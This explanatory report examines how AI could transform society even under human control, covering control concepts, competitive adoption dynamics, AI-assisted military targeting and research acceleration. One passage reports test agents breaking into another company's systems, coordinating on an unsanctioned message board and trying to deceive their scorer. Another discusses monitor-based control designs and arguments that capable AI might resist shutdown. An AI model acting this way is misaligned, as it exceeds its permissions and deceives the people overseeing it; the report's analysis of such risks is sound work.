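# How AI could transform civilisation even if humans keep control of it

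## What "AI under human control" means

Most research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) has dealt with systems that behave in ways their makers never intended, or with people who use working systems to do harm. A smaller literature considers how the economy, the state and everyday life could change radically even if the systems work and most of the people who run them mean well. The usual comparison is the industrial revolution. Steam engines did what their owners wanted, and a farming country became an urban one without any mill owner deciding that it should.

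This report is about the possibility that AI could bring a change as large as any in history, even if people keep control of it. Writers use both "control" and "transformation" in several senses, and much of their disagreement comes from mixing up these senses.

### How large a change counts as transformative

The common term for AI with effects on that scale is "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, under which any one of these would be enough:

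- AI systems can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some technology that later drives such a transition.
- AI systems can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

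The definition is based on an AI's effects, not how it works inside. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the economically valuable work that people can do, would very probably qualify. A much narrower system that sped up a few important sciences might qualify too. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more, but said the only defensible position was to be very uncertain. Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress how extreme a change it meant, because people also use "transformative" for much smaller things.

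A threshold that high excludes a lot, including electricity. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) therefore proposed three levels that differ in breadth (how many parts of life change) and extremity (how large the change is for its time).

| Level | What changes | Historical parallel | Possible routes for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
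| Broadly transformative | Most important aspects of life, typically with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Language interfaces, automated decision-making |
| Radically transformative | The basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most jobs, or automate much of science |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative AI" for their middle level. Karnofsky uses the same term for a threshold that corresponds to their top level. To avoid confusion, this report uses "transformative AI" without a qualifier only in Karnofsky's sense.

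All the levels involve practically irreversible change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change irreversible when its effects last, when revoking it is impossible or extremely costly, and when it creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent. "Practically" means that nobody has to prove the change is permanent. It is enough that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. Electricity meets the condition because hospitals and trade rely on it so heavily that abolishing it would kill people on a vast scale. Nuclear weapons meet it because every great power now has to reckon with them, and scrapping the warheads would not erase the knowledge of how to build them. They leave racial and gender bias in AI systems outside their framework, because society has made progress against such bias and so can, to a significant degree,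 reverse it.

An irreversible change can be good, and few people want to give up electric light for candles. But if the change is a mistake, the mistake lasts. A closely related idea is lock-in, where a path becomes too hard to leave.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that historians do not agree on any single technology as the cause of the industrial revolution, and attribute it instead to a cluster of technologies together with social factors. They think AI may be such a cluster in itself, since the same methods yield language systems, machine vision and robotics. The levels of transformation also do not have to arrive in order. Nuclear weapons transformed war but led to nothing broader, at least directly. A radical transformation might also come without smaller ones first as a warning.

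### Three meanings of control

"Control" is an even looser term. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that even people who write at length about losing control of AI seldom define control. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have control, a person, a firm or humanity as a whole must be able to choose and revise goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts whose aims fit those of the whole.

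On this definition, control belongs to a particular person or group at a particular level, so one group can have it while another has lost it. Machines that obey people may still not produce the results people want. Chin and colleagues give the analogy of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook. People can also lose control through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it.

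In an imaginary city, every landlord uses an AI system to set rents. Each landlord can check the system's proposals, overrule them or switch the system off. This is *operator control*, where the operator is the person, firm or government whose instructions the system follows. An AI system that permits operator control is *controllable AI*. The city also has *societal control* if it can see how these systems together affect rents and change the result if it dislikes what it sees. Its residents have *popular control* if ordinary people, and not only officials or the biggest landlords, have a real say in how landlords use the systems and in what the city does about them.

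Any of these can exist without the others. Every landlord may have a perfectly obedient AI system while rents across the city change in ways that no landlord planned and no public office can measure. A competent autocracy could manage the rental market closely without consulting anyone. Residents could elect a new council every four years that has neither the data nor the powers to change anything.

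The assumption that AI stays under human control covers only operator control. Assuming societal control as well would rule out unwanted drift from the start, because society could then notice and correct every unwanted effect.

### AI as a resource that people steer

Operators may not be able to control systems far more capable than people. Some theorists of AI safety have argued that a very capable system would acquire resources and resist being switched off, whatever its final goal. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, by the researcher Eric Drexler, gives the fullest account of how operators could keep control. Drexler treats intelligence as a resource, a growing capacity to get things done that people can direct. He thinks people imagine "an AI" with plans of its own because they are used to thinking about living things. Evolution made survival the precondition for everything else an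 animal does, but developers optimise a model to perform tasks, not to survive. They can also separate learning from use, so that a finished model works without modifying itself.

Drexler accepts that a system which persistently pursued unbounded goals would have reason to gather resources and protect itself. The disputed point is whether high capability requires such a system. Drexler thinks it does not, and offers as a model the way institutions already run undertakings too large for any one person to understand, such as sending spacecraft to the Moon. Applied to AI, the arrangement works like this:

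1. Several AI models compete to draw up plans and to criticise each other's.
2. People choose among the plans, while other AI systems point out problems and trade-offs.
3. Specialised systems carry out the chosen plan as bounded tasks, each with a defined scope, authority and budget.
4. Monitoring systems report on the results, and people revise the plan or the goal itself.

A system with a bounded task gains nothing from endless resources, because finishing on time and within budget means using less. Collusion among its parts is difficult because proposers, critics and monitors have opposed roles. People can then trust the arrangement as a whole without needing any single component to be reliable. In an essay on the Alignment Forum, Drexler calls this arrangement an "open agency", in contrast to a single opaque agent.

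Such an arrangement would greatly expand what Drexler calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. Drexler expects AI to get round many apparent bottlenecks by replacing whole processes, or by bypassing inflexible organisations altogether. All this is conditional analysis, an account of what would be possible under certain assumptions, and Drexler disclaims prediction. (Drexler's hopes for cooperation between rival states rest on further assumptions.)

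If Drexler is right on every technical point, each institution that organises its AI this way would have a strong form of operator control. His design has people choose among the plans, but it does not specify which people. It also does not coordinate the many institutions that could each be pursuing their own well-reviewed plans in competition with one another. Drexler's steerable AI would make a transformation of society more likely, and that transformation could happen without anyone steering it.

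In late 2026, operator control is still an assumption. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study for the independent evaluator METR, that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, now leads 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

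Control has not kept pace. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not know until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, examines Anthropic's account of the risk from misaligned models, using only the company's internal report. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The break-in is also relevant to Drexler's confidence about collusion, because the agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and tried to deceive the program that scored them. But it was hardly a trial of Drexler's design, since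 the agents were all working on the same test and had no rival critics among them.

### Effects that nobody intends

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts had come to classify every risk from AI as either an accident or a misuse. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to a careless engineer or a malicious user. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means also examining how a technology changes the incentives and options that people face. These *structural effects* can do harm or good even when operators keep control of AI and there is no accident or misuse.

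Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the role of railways in the outbreak of the First World War. European armies depended on trains to mobilise, and the timetables interlocked. On one prominent interpretation, this forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions. Even leaders with defensive aims had reason, on this view, to move early, because a country that mobilised late or in part risked being caught unready. The trains themselves worked as their designers intended. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the case shows how such a mechanism could work but is weak evidence that it did.

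A practical way to distinguish structural risks from accidents and misuse is to imagine one person behaving differently. A more careful engineer would have made a large difference to an accident, as would a better-deterred criminal to a misuse. If the cause is structural, a change in one person's behaviour would leave the level of risk much the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

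Their main example from AI concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's submarines and missiles, the second state might fear losing its forces and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. A resulting war might involve no AI systems. They also list slower effects, including monopoly (if AI favours large firms), the replacement of workers and the erosion of privacy.

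Structure also affects technology. Investigators found that an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars, at a time when the chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Competitive pressure like this can lead a company to use safe technology unsafely.

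Structural explanations are hard to test in advance, though easy to construct after the event. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer more questions than predictions. They ask, for example, whether a technology makes attack and defence harder to tell apart, or makes a contest look winner-take-all. Answering these questions requires evidence about particular markets, governments and ways of life.

### Why good parts need not make a good whole

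An AI system is aligned if it acts in accordance with human intentions or values, and developers usually treat alignment as a property of one system. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026), a computer scientist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, grants for the sake of argument that a system is aligned, but maintains that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of systems may not be aligned even if each one is.

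If each model's alignment justifies deploying it, that justification has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned models. If developers need a separate standard for the group, then aligning each model does not guarantee that the group is aligned. The same problem arises when the group interacts with people and institutions under changing incentives, so someone has to establish alignment again at every level.

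Predictive policing shows how this can happen with very simple software. A program sends more officers to one district, the officers observe more crime there, and the program learns from their records and sends more officers still. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but a 2018 study by Ensign and colleagues, which Großmann cites, showed that the loop can keep escalating even when the officers' records accurately reflect the crime rate wherever they go.

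Großmann also draws on recent experiments with groups of AI agents. Shen and colleagues built multi-agent organisations from models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The organisations met business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on ethical criteria. De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion, and found that conformity could push a whole population towards the opposite opinion. These results are suggestive at best. Großmann concedes that the studies use different definitions of alignment and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. A sceptic could therefore reasonably attribute the groups' failures to flaws in the individual agents.

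The logical point still holds despite that reply, but it shows only that a good outcome isn't guaranteed, not that a bad one is likely. Self-interested decisions in a market often add up to results that most people welcome. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect people and institutions to go on mediating its effects. Großmann agrees but argues that institutions themselves adapt to new capabilities and incentives, which can create new risks. Another objection is that alignment is only meant to prevent catastrophes. The reply is that nobody can reliably identify the paths to catastrophe in advance. That seems right for some paths but overstated as a general rule, since people foresaw the danger of nuclear war.

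### The argument in outline

Put together, these ideas yield an argument with seven premises:

1. AI systems become able to do a large share of the work that people now do, at similar or lower cost.
2. The systems are controllable: they do what their operators intend, and the operators can correct or stop them.
3. Operators adopt AI for their own reasons, and competition makes it costly for any one of them to hold back.
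4. Many separate decisions to adopt AI together change the incentives and options that people face, in ways that no operator chose and none can reverse alone.
5. Some of these structural effects are comparable in size to the industrial revolution, and some become practically irreversible.
6. Existing institutions do not reliably correct the unwanted effects before that happens.
7. Deliberate collective action can improve on what would otherwise come about.

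The first six support the conclusion that controllable AI could transform civilisation in directions nobody chose. All seven together support *steering*, or deliberate collective influence on which AI applications spread, how fast, and who gains from them.

Controllability is the only premise assumed for the sake of argument. It grants that engineers will solve the problem of AI safety, so if the argument still holds, better engineering of individual systems will not answer it. The other premises are claims about the world, and much depends on how fast AI spreads. If it spreads over fifty years, legislatures, courts and schools have time to notice what is happening and respond, much as industrial countries eventually regulated their factories. They would have far less time if it spread over five. Someone who accepts that AI will change society profoundly and without a plan may still oppose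 steering that change, because they expect governments to do it badly, or in the interest of whoever already holds power.

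## Why competition drives the adoption of AI

Operators who fully control their AI systems can still feel forced to use them more than they would like. Suppose two banks lend to small businesses in the same town. Each can have its AI system advise the loan officers, who go on making the decisions, or let the system decide alone, which is faster and cheaper. Both banks would rather keep their officers in charge, because officers notice things that are missing from the file and can explain a refusal. They may both end up automating anyway:

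1. One bank automates and starts approving loans in minutes.
2. Customers leave the other bank, which takes a week.
3. The second bank automates too, or shrinks.
4. With both automated, neither is faster than the other, and both have lost their officers' judgement.

### The adoption game

In the table, the first number in each cell is Bank A's payoff and the second is Bank B's. A payoff covers everything the bank cares about.

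| | Bank B keeps people in charge | Bank B automates |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A keeps people in charge | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Bank A automates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If bank B keeps people in charge, bank A gets a payoff of 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by holding back. The same is true for B, so each bank does better by automating, whatever the other does. Both therefore automate and get 2, when they could have had 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both banks still control their systems and could switch them off, but a bank that did so alone would drop from 2 to 1.

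A promise to hold back does not help, because each bank still gains by breaking it, but a penalty works if it costs an automating bank more than 1. With a fine of 1.5, a bank gets 2.5 if it automates alone and 0.5 if both automate, so it does better by holding back whatever its rival does. Both banks then hold back and get 3 each, and neither pays the fine.

A verified agreement can make it worthwhile for both banks not to automate. Suppose they make the choice again every year, each can inspect the other's lending, and each will automate for good if it catches the other cheating. A bank that cheats gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). A bank therefore has no financial reason to cheat if it values next year's profits at least half as much as this year's. If inspection is slow or unreliable, a bank that cheats keeps its advantage for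 longer, so the agreement is harder to sustain.

The outcome also depends on how much a bank gains by automating alone. If that payoff were 2.5 instead of 4, a bank that expected its rival to hold back would hold back too, but one that expected its rival to automate would still automate. Both banks might then hold back or both might automate, depending on what each expected of the other, and either outcome could persist. If both banks did better after automating than before, say 5 each, competition would push them towards an outcome they both preferred. So competition alone does not make adoption harmful. Joint adoption is harmful when it destroys something the operators value, or hurts people whose interests are not included in the payoffs.

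*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives payoffs like these from a model of a market in which several identical firms each decide what share of their workers' tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. But the worker who loses the job used to spend part of that wage on the industry's products, so the industry loses sales. With *N* firms sharing the market equally, the firm that automated the task bears only 1/*N* of that loss, and its rivals bear the rest.

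In one of the paper's illustrations, AI costs 30 per cent of a wage, so each automated task saves a firm 0.70 of a wage. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost pay elsewhere, and workers spend half their income on the industry's goods, so each automated task costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of a wage in sales. That loss is spread across seven firms, so the firm that automates the task loses only 0.05 of a wage in sales. Given the model's rising costs of integrating AI, each firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks, even though it foresees the outcome and all seven would make the highest profits at 35 per cent.

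Voluntary pacts fail in the model, as they do in the two-bank game, because members gain by defecting, outsiders go on automating, and firms cannot observe how much their rivals have automated. A universal basic income raises everyone's minimum income but does not change what a firm gains by automating one more task. A tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that automating it causes rivals (0.30 of a wage in the example), brings automation back to 35 per cent. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, the effect would reverse and firms would automate too little.

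In a full prisoner's dilemma, firms would automate everything even though all owners would have earned more by automating nothing. The model produces this result only if integration costs nothing and each automated task loses the industry more in sales than it saves by replacing workers. On the figures above, the second condition holds only if AI costs more than 65 per cent of a wage. If AI were very cheap and integration cost nothing, owners as a group would profit from full automation and workers would bear the losses.

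Laboratory evidence on how people behave in such races is suggestive but mixed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that a player would suffer a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that players' general attitude to risk would matter, but neither prediction held.

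The researchers also found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The effect of the opponent's choice was robust, but the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so the results need replication. Volunteers playing for small stakes are also in a very different situation from the board of an AI company.

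There is less evidence from the industry, but it supports the same conclusion. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, links competitive pressure to shorter ethics reviews of new systems. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent expects firms to release models even when they know outsized harms are probable. Another thinks there are "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics". If so, firms may gain less from moving alone than they believe.

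### Dafoe's theory of competition and technology

Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the structural risks paper described earlier and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thinks this kind of pressure explains much of the history of technology. Critics of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology, have long argued that a new invention only opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. Dafoe replied, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

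Any group can ignore a new technology or use it as it likes. But if one group uses it to gain more wealth or military strength, the others come under pressure, because they will lose resources and territory to that group unless they adopt it too. In the long run, the ways of life that remain are those whose followers can support and defend themselves, whether or not people would have chosen to live that way.

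Open conflict can be rare in this account because people anticipate it. Dafoe compares this to aircraft design, where engineers can find a good wing by testing models in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of planes. Governments and firms likewise imagine what a rival might do and adapt in advance. This makes the theory harder to test, because a historian who studies the decision to adapt will find people who believe in national greatness or free markets, but no immediate threat from a rival.

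Dafoe looked for a society that had clearly chosen to reject a powerful technology, and found one in Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 250 years, largely closed the country to the outside world and restricted firearms. Their government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. (Dafoe says the Japanese forgot the technology altogether, but some production continued.) In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships that could move against the wind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to use if they wanted a bombardment to stop, and said he would return the next year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, whose leaders set out to learn everything they could from Western industry.

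The Tokugawa restrictions were a real choice and lasted for generations, but only as long as no stronger power was willing and able to end them. Rob Wiblin, Dafoe's interviewer, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan from the pressure that a country on the Asian steppe would have felt much earlier.

Dafoe's other, milder example is Britain's electricity supply, which long came from many small, local systems. The historian Thomas Hughes thought these suited the country's idea of democracy. They survived until about the Second World War, when their extra cost became too great and Britain moved to a national grid.

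Other historians also link rivalry to invention. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Precis* (2016), William McNeill attributed faster technological change since about 1500 to the interaction of market competition and military force. Andrade's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) links improvements in European guns to a century of warfare ending with Napoleon, and the lack of similar improvements in China to a long peace before the Opium Wars.

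China is a harder case for the theory than Japan. The Western threat was a turning point for both countries, as Koyama (2018) argues, but Japan responded by building a modern state while China's response was more limited. Initial weakness does not explain the difference, since the Qing empire had wealth, a large population and centuries of experience with efficient bureaucracy, according to *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (2025). It also bought and built modern equipment, including an armoured steam fleet, and still lost to Japan in 1894–95. Andrade attributes the defeat to political institutions rather than technology.

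Dafoe can reply that China did suffer for failing to adapt, as the theory predicts. But the theory allows a society either to adapt or to suffer for not adapting, so it is little help in predicting what any particular society will do. It is better for predicting which ways of life will be common after a century of competition.

### The constructivist reply

Writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul described technology almost as a force with its own will, dragging people along. From about the 1980s, a generation of sociologists and historians known as social constructivists rejected this view. They studied in detail how particular technologies developed, and found that the people involved had competing ideas, interests and plans. Nobody who worked on early bicycles, for example, knew what a bicycle would end up looking like. Many designs were abandoned, and a different one might have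 become the standard.

Military historians have had a similar dispute over whether gunpowder transformed states. *Guns and Government*, a comparison of Europe and Japan, describes how critics of the idea have replaced it with accounts that involve many causes and a good deal of chance. It also notes that the critics have not agreed on an alternative, which helps explain why the simpler story remains popular.

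The constructivists also object on political grounds. If people believe that a technology is coming whatever they do, they stop asking whether they want it, and those who profit from it escape responsibility. Dotson (2015) examines how citizens come to see certain technologies as unavoidable, and treats that belief as a threat to democracy. This objection is strongest in the version of the adoption game where moving alone pays 2.5, because there the belief that automation is inevitable can cause the banks to automate. In the original version, where moving alone pays 4, each bank automates whatever it believes about the other.

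Dafoe thinks both schools can be right, depending mainly on the scale they study. Scholars who study individual workshops and meetings tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find regular patterns. He compares them to scientists who study waves. Some have shown that wind makes ripples, and others that stones do. A third notices that the water rises and falls with the position of the Moon, but cannot say why. The others would be wrong to dismiss the tides just because they see no mechanism for them in a bucket of water, but the tides do not explain the ripples either.

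How freely people can choose also depends on how strong the competition is. A local decision about a building or a work of art is mostly up to the people involved. When people need resources to spread their way of life, or have to defend it, outside pressure leaves them fewer options. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined in the modern era and that culture is more global, both of which may give societies more room to choose. He also notes that warnings about falling behind an adversary still strongly influence domestic politics.

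### Technologies that societies have restrained

Human cloning is the usual example of a technology that societies could pursue but do not. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned human cloning, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Nobody has credibly shown that they have produced a cloned child.

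Constructivists can attribute the bans on human cloning to public debate and moral revulsion. But Dafoe's theory also fits the case, because cloning offers little competitive advantage. A cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other, and a country without clones does not lose trade or territory to a country that has them. In the terms of the game, a country gains less by moving alone than it does when all countries hold back. The case shows that societies can restrain a technology, but not that they can do so when restraint would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

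Even military rivals can hold back for decades if they can check on each other. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but included no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, by contrast, let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's sites, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. That treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violations.

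Many uses of AI offer large gains to anyone who adopts them while others abstain, and AI software is harder to count than missiles. Restricting much of AI is therefore more like restricting germ weapons than cloning. But some applications may offer so little advantage that a society can refuse them without losing much.

### Maven and the tempo of war

In war, the advantage AI offers is often speed. Dafoe recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs set off one another's sales and briefly wiped out trillions of dollars in paper value, though no trader intended it. Exchanges can halt trading and reverse the deals, but nobody can do the same with missiles. The military analyst Paul Scharre, whom Dafoe cites, worries about a "flash escalation" in which automated forces escalate a crisis before their governments have time to think.

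No war has yet run entirely at that speed, but in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, people still formally made the decisions while the pace around them rose. The US military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and recommends targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and had struck 13,000 after a month. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools helped leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react".

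A thousand targets a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, though each may receive more attention than that because many teams work at once and planners prepare some targets in advance. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, calls the time operators have to review each target "exceedingly small". Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not amount to human control if there is too little time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

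On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while a UN mission reported 157 deaths. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations. The Pentagon began an inquiry in March but had not released its findings by 26 November.

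AI's role remains unresolved. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, but this is not a published finding. Press accounts citing US officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

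Outdated intelligence could also have misled people working without AI. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed, but the military had not adequately updated its record of it. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, with no AI on board, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

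Supporters of Maven say that it makes targeting more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians, which in fact increased. This does not prove that Maven caused the increase, and the findings may not apply to a much larger war fought with a later version of the system.

It is also unclear whether the speed has brought the advantage that justified it. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. If so, the military has accepted the downsides of automation for a benefit that may not exist, and the pressure to keep up with rivals can lead other armies to do the same. Competition would correct the mistake only if somebody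 measured the results. Lewis sees more risk in failing to check them than in whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

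## How AI research labour could speed up technology

AI could speed up the development of new technologies, because AI systems may come to do research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can stand in for human researchers, a hundred years of technological progress will probably happen in ten. They call this a *technology explosion*. The decade begins when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do, a point they call parity and expect within about twenty years. Their argument does not depend on AI escaping human control.

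### The last century in ten years

To convey the speed, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years, starting in 1925. Pilots would first cross the Pacific without stopping before that year was out, and astronauts would walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Physicists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

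Abundant AI labour would speed up invention without making people think, argue or learn any faster, and elections would still be held every few years. If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would take the same course in less time. Instead, the effect would be much the same as if technology advanced at its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a different and much riskier decision. AI advisers might help, but people would still need time to take in the advice and agree on what to do.

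### How fast AI research effort is growing

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year worldwide. AI research effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse measure by the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution, depends on how capable the models are and how many copies are running. Both depend on compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. In March 2025 they estimated these growth rates:

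| Input | Growth per year | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 4.5-fold | More capable models |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | 3-fold | The same ability from less compute |
| Efficiency of running a model of given ability | About 10-fold | More copies from the same compute |
| Compute for running models | 2.5-fold | More copies |

Together, the last two rows imply that developers could run about 25 times as many copies each year as the year before if they kept the models' ability fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this understates the growth in research effort, because developers can also use the gains to build better models.

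*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, gives a more cautious estimate. It multiplies annual gains from cheaper hardware (1.5-fold), more investment (2.5-fold) and better algorithms (3-fold), and rounds the result down to tenfold a year. It calculates that even if investment stopped growing, the compute cost of a fixed task would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years.

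MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing about 600 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth of 2,400 per cent compared with 4 per cent. Measured by how often each doubles, AI effort grows about 80 times faster, since it doubles between four and five times a year and human effort doubles about once in eighteen years.

Fast growth in AI's contribution makes little difference while AI does only a tiny share of the research, but that stage can end abruptly. Suppose AI contributes 1 per cent as much as people do and its contribution grows 25-fold a year. Total research effort rises by about a quarter in the first year and reaches seven times its starting level by the end of the second. This calculation assumes that AI labour can fully substitute for human labour, and that assumption needs the most justification.

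MacAskill and Moorhouse thought in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they hit limits such as power supply. In their conservative scenario, parity arrives only after training compute has stopped growing, but better algorithms and more compute for running models still raise research effort fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the following decade.

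Their aggressive scenario adds a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve the algorithms that produce better AI systems. Such a loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance, through many successive doublings. Many inventions help their inventors a little without starting such a loop. The first successful office photocopier, for example, presumably saved its makers some time but did not lead to ever faster progress in photocopiers. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop in AI at roughly even, but their main conclusion does not depend on it.

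### Why ten times the speed takes a thousand times the effort

Ten times as much research effort would not make technology advance ten times as fast. People who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more effort. Economists call this "fishing out". MacAskill and Moorhouse represent both effects with a standard equation from growth economics:

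growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent on S is below one because of duplication, and dividing by A^2.4 makes progress slow down as technology advances. Both exponents come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who assumed the first and estimated the second from American data for 1930 to 2015. The calculation then runs as follows:

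1. At present, effort grows by 4 per cent a year. The equation then gives steady technological growth of 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year.
2. To advance ten times as fast, S^0.75 has to be ten times as large. Effort therefore has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
3. At the new speed, ideas also become harder to find ten times as quickly. Effort has to keep growing by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, which multiplies it by about 29 over the decade.
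4. Altogether, effort has to rise by a factor of 21.5 × 29, or about 620.

The total is a little low because the third step understates compound growth. A hundred years of growth at 4 per cent would multiply effort by about 50, not 29, and raise the total to nearly 1,100. Later in the argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a round figure of 1,000, which is about what research effort would reach if it doubled every year for ten years.

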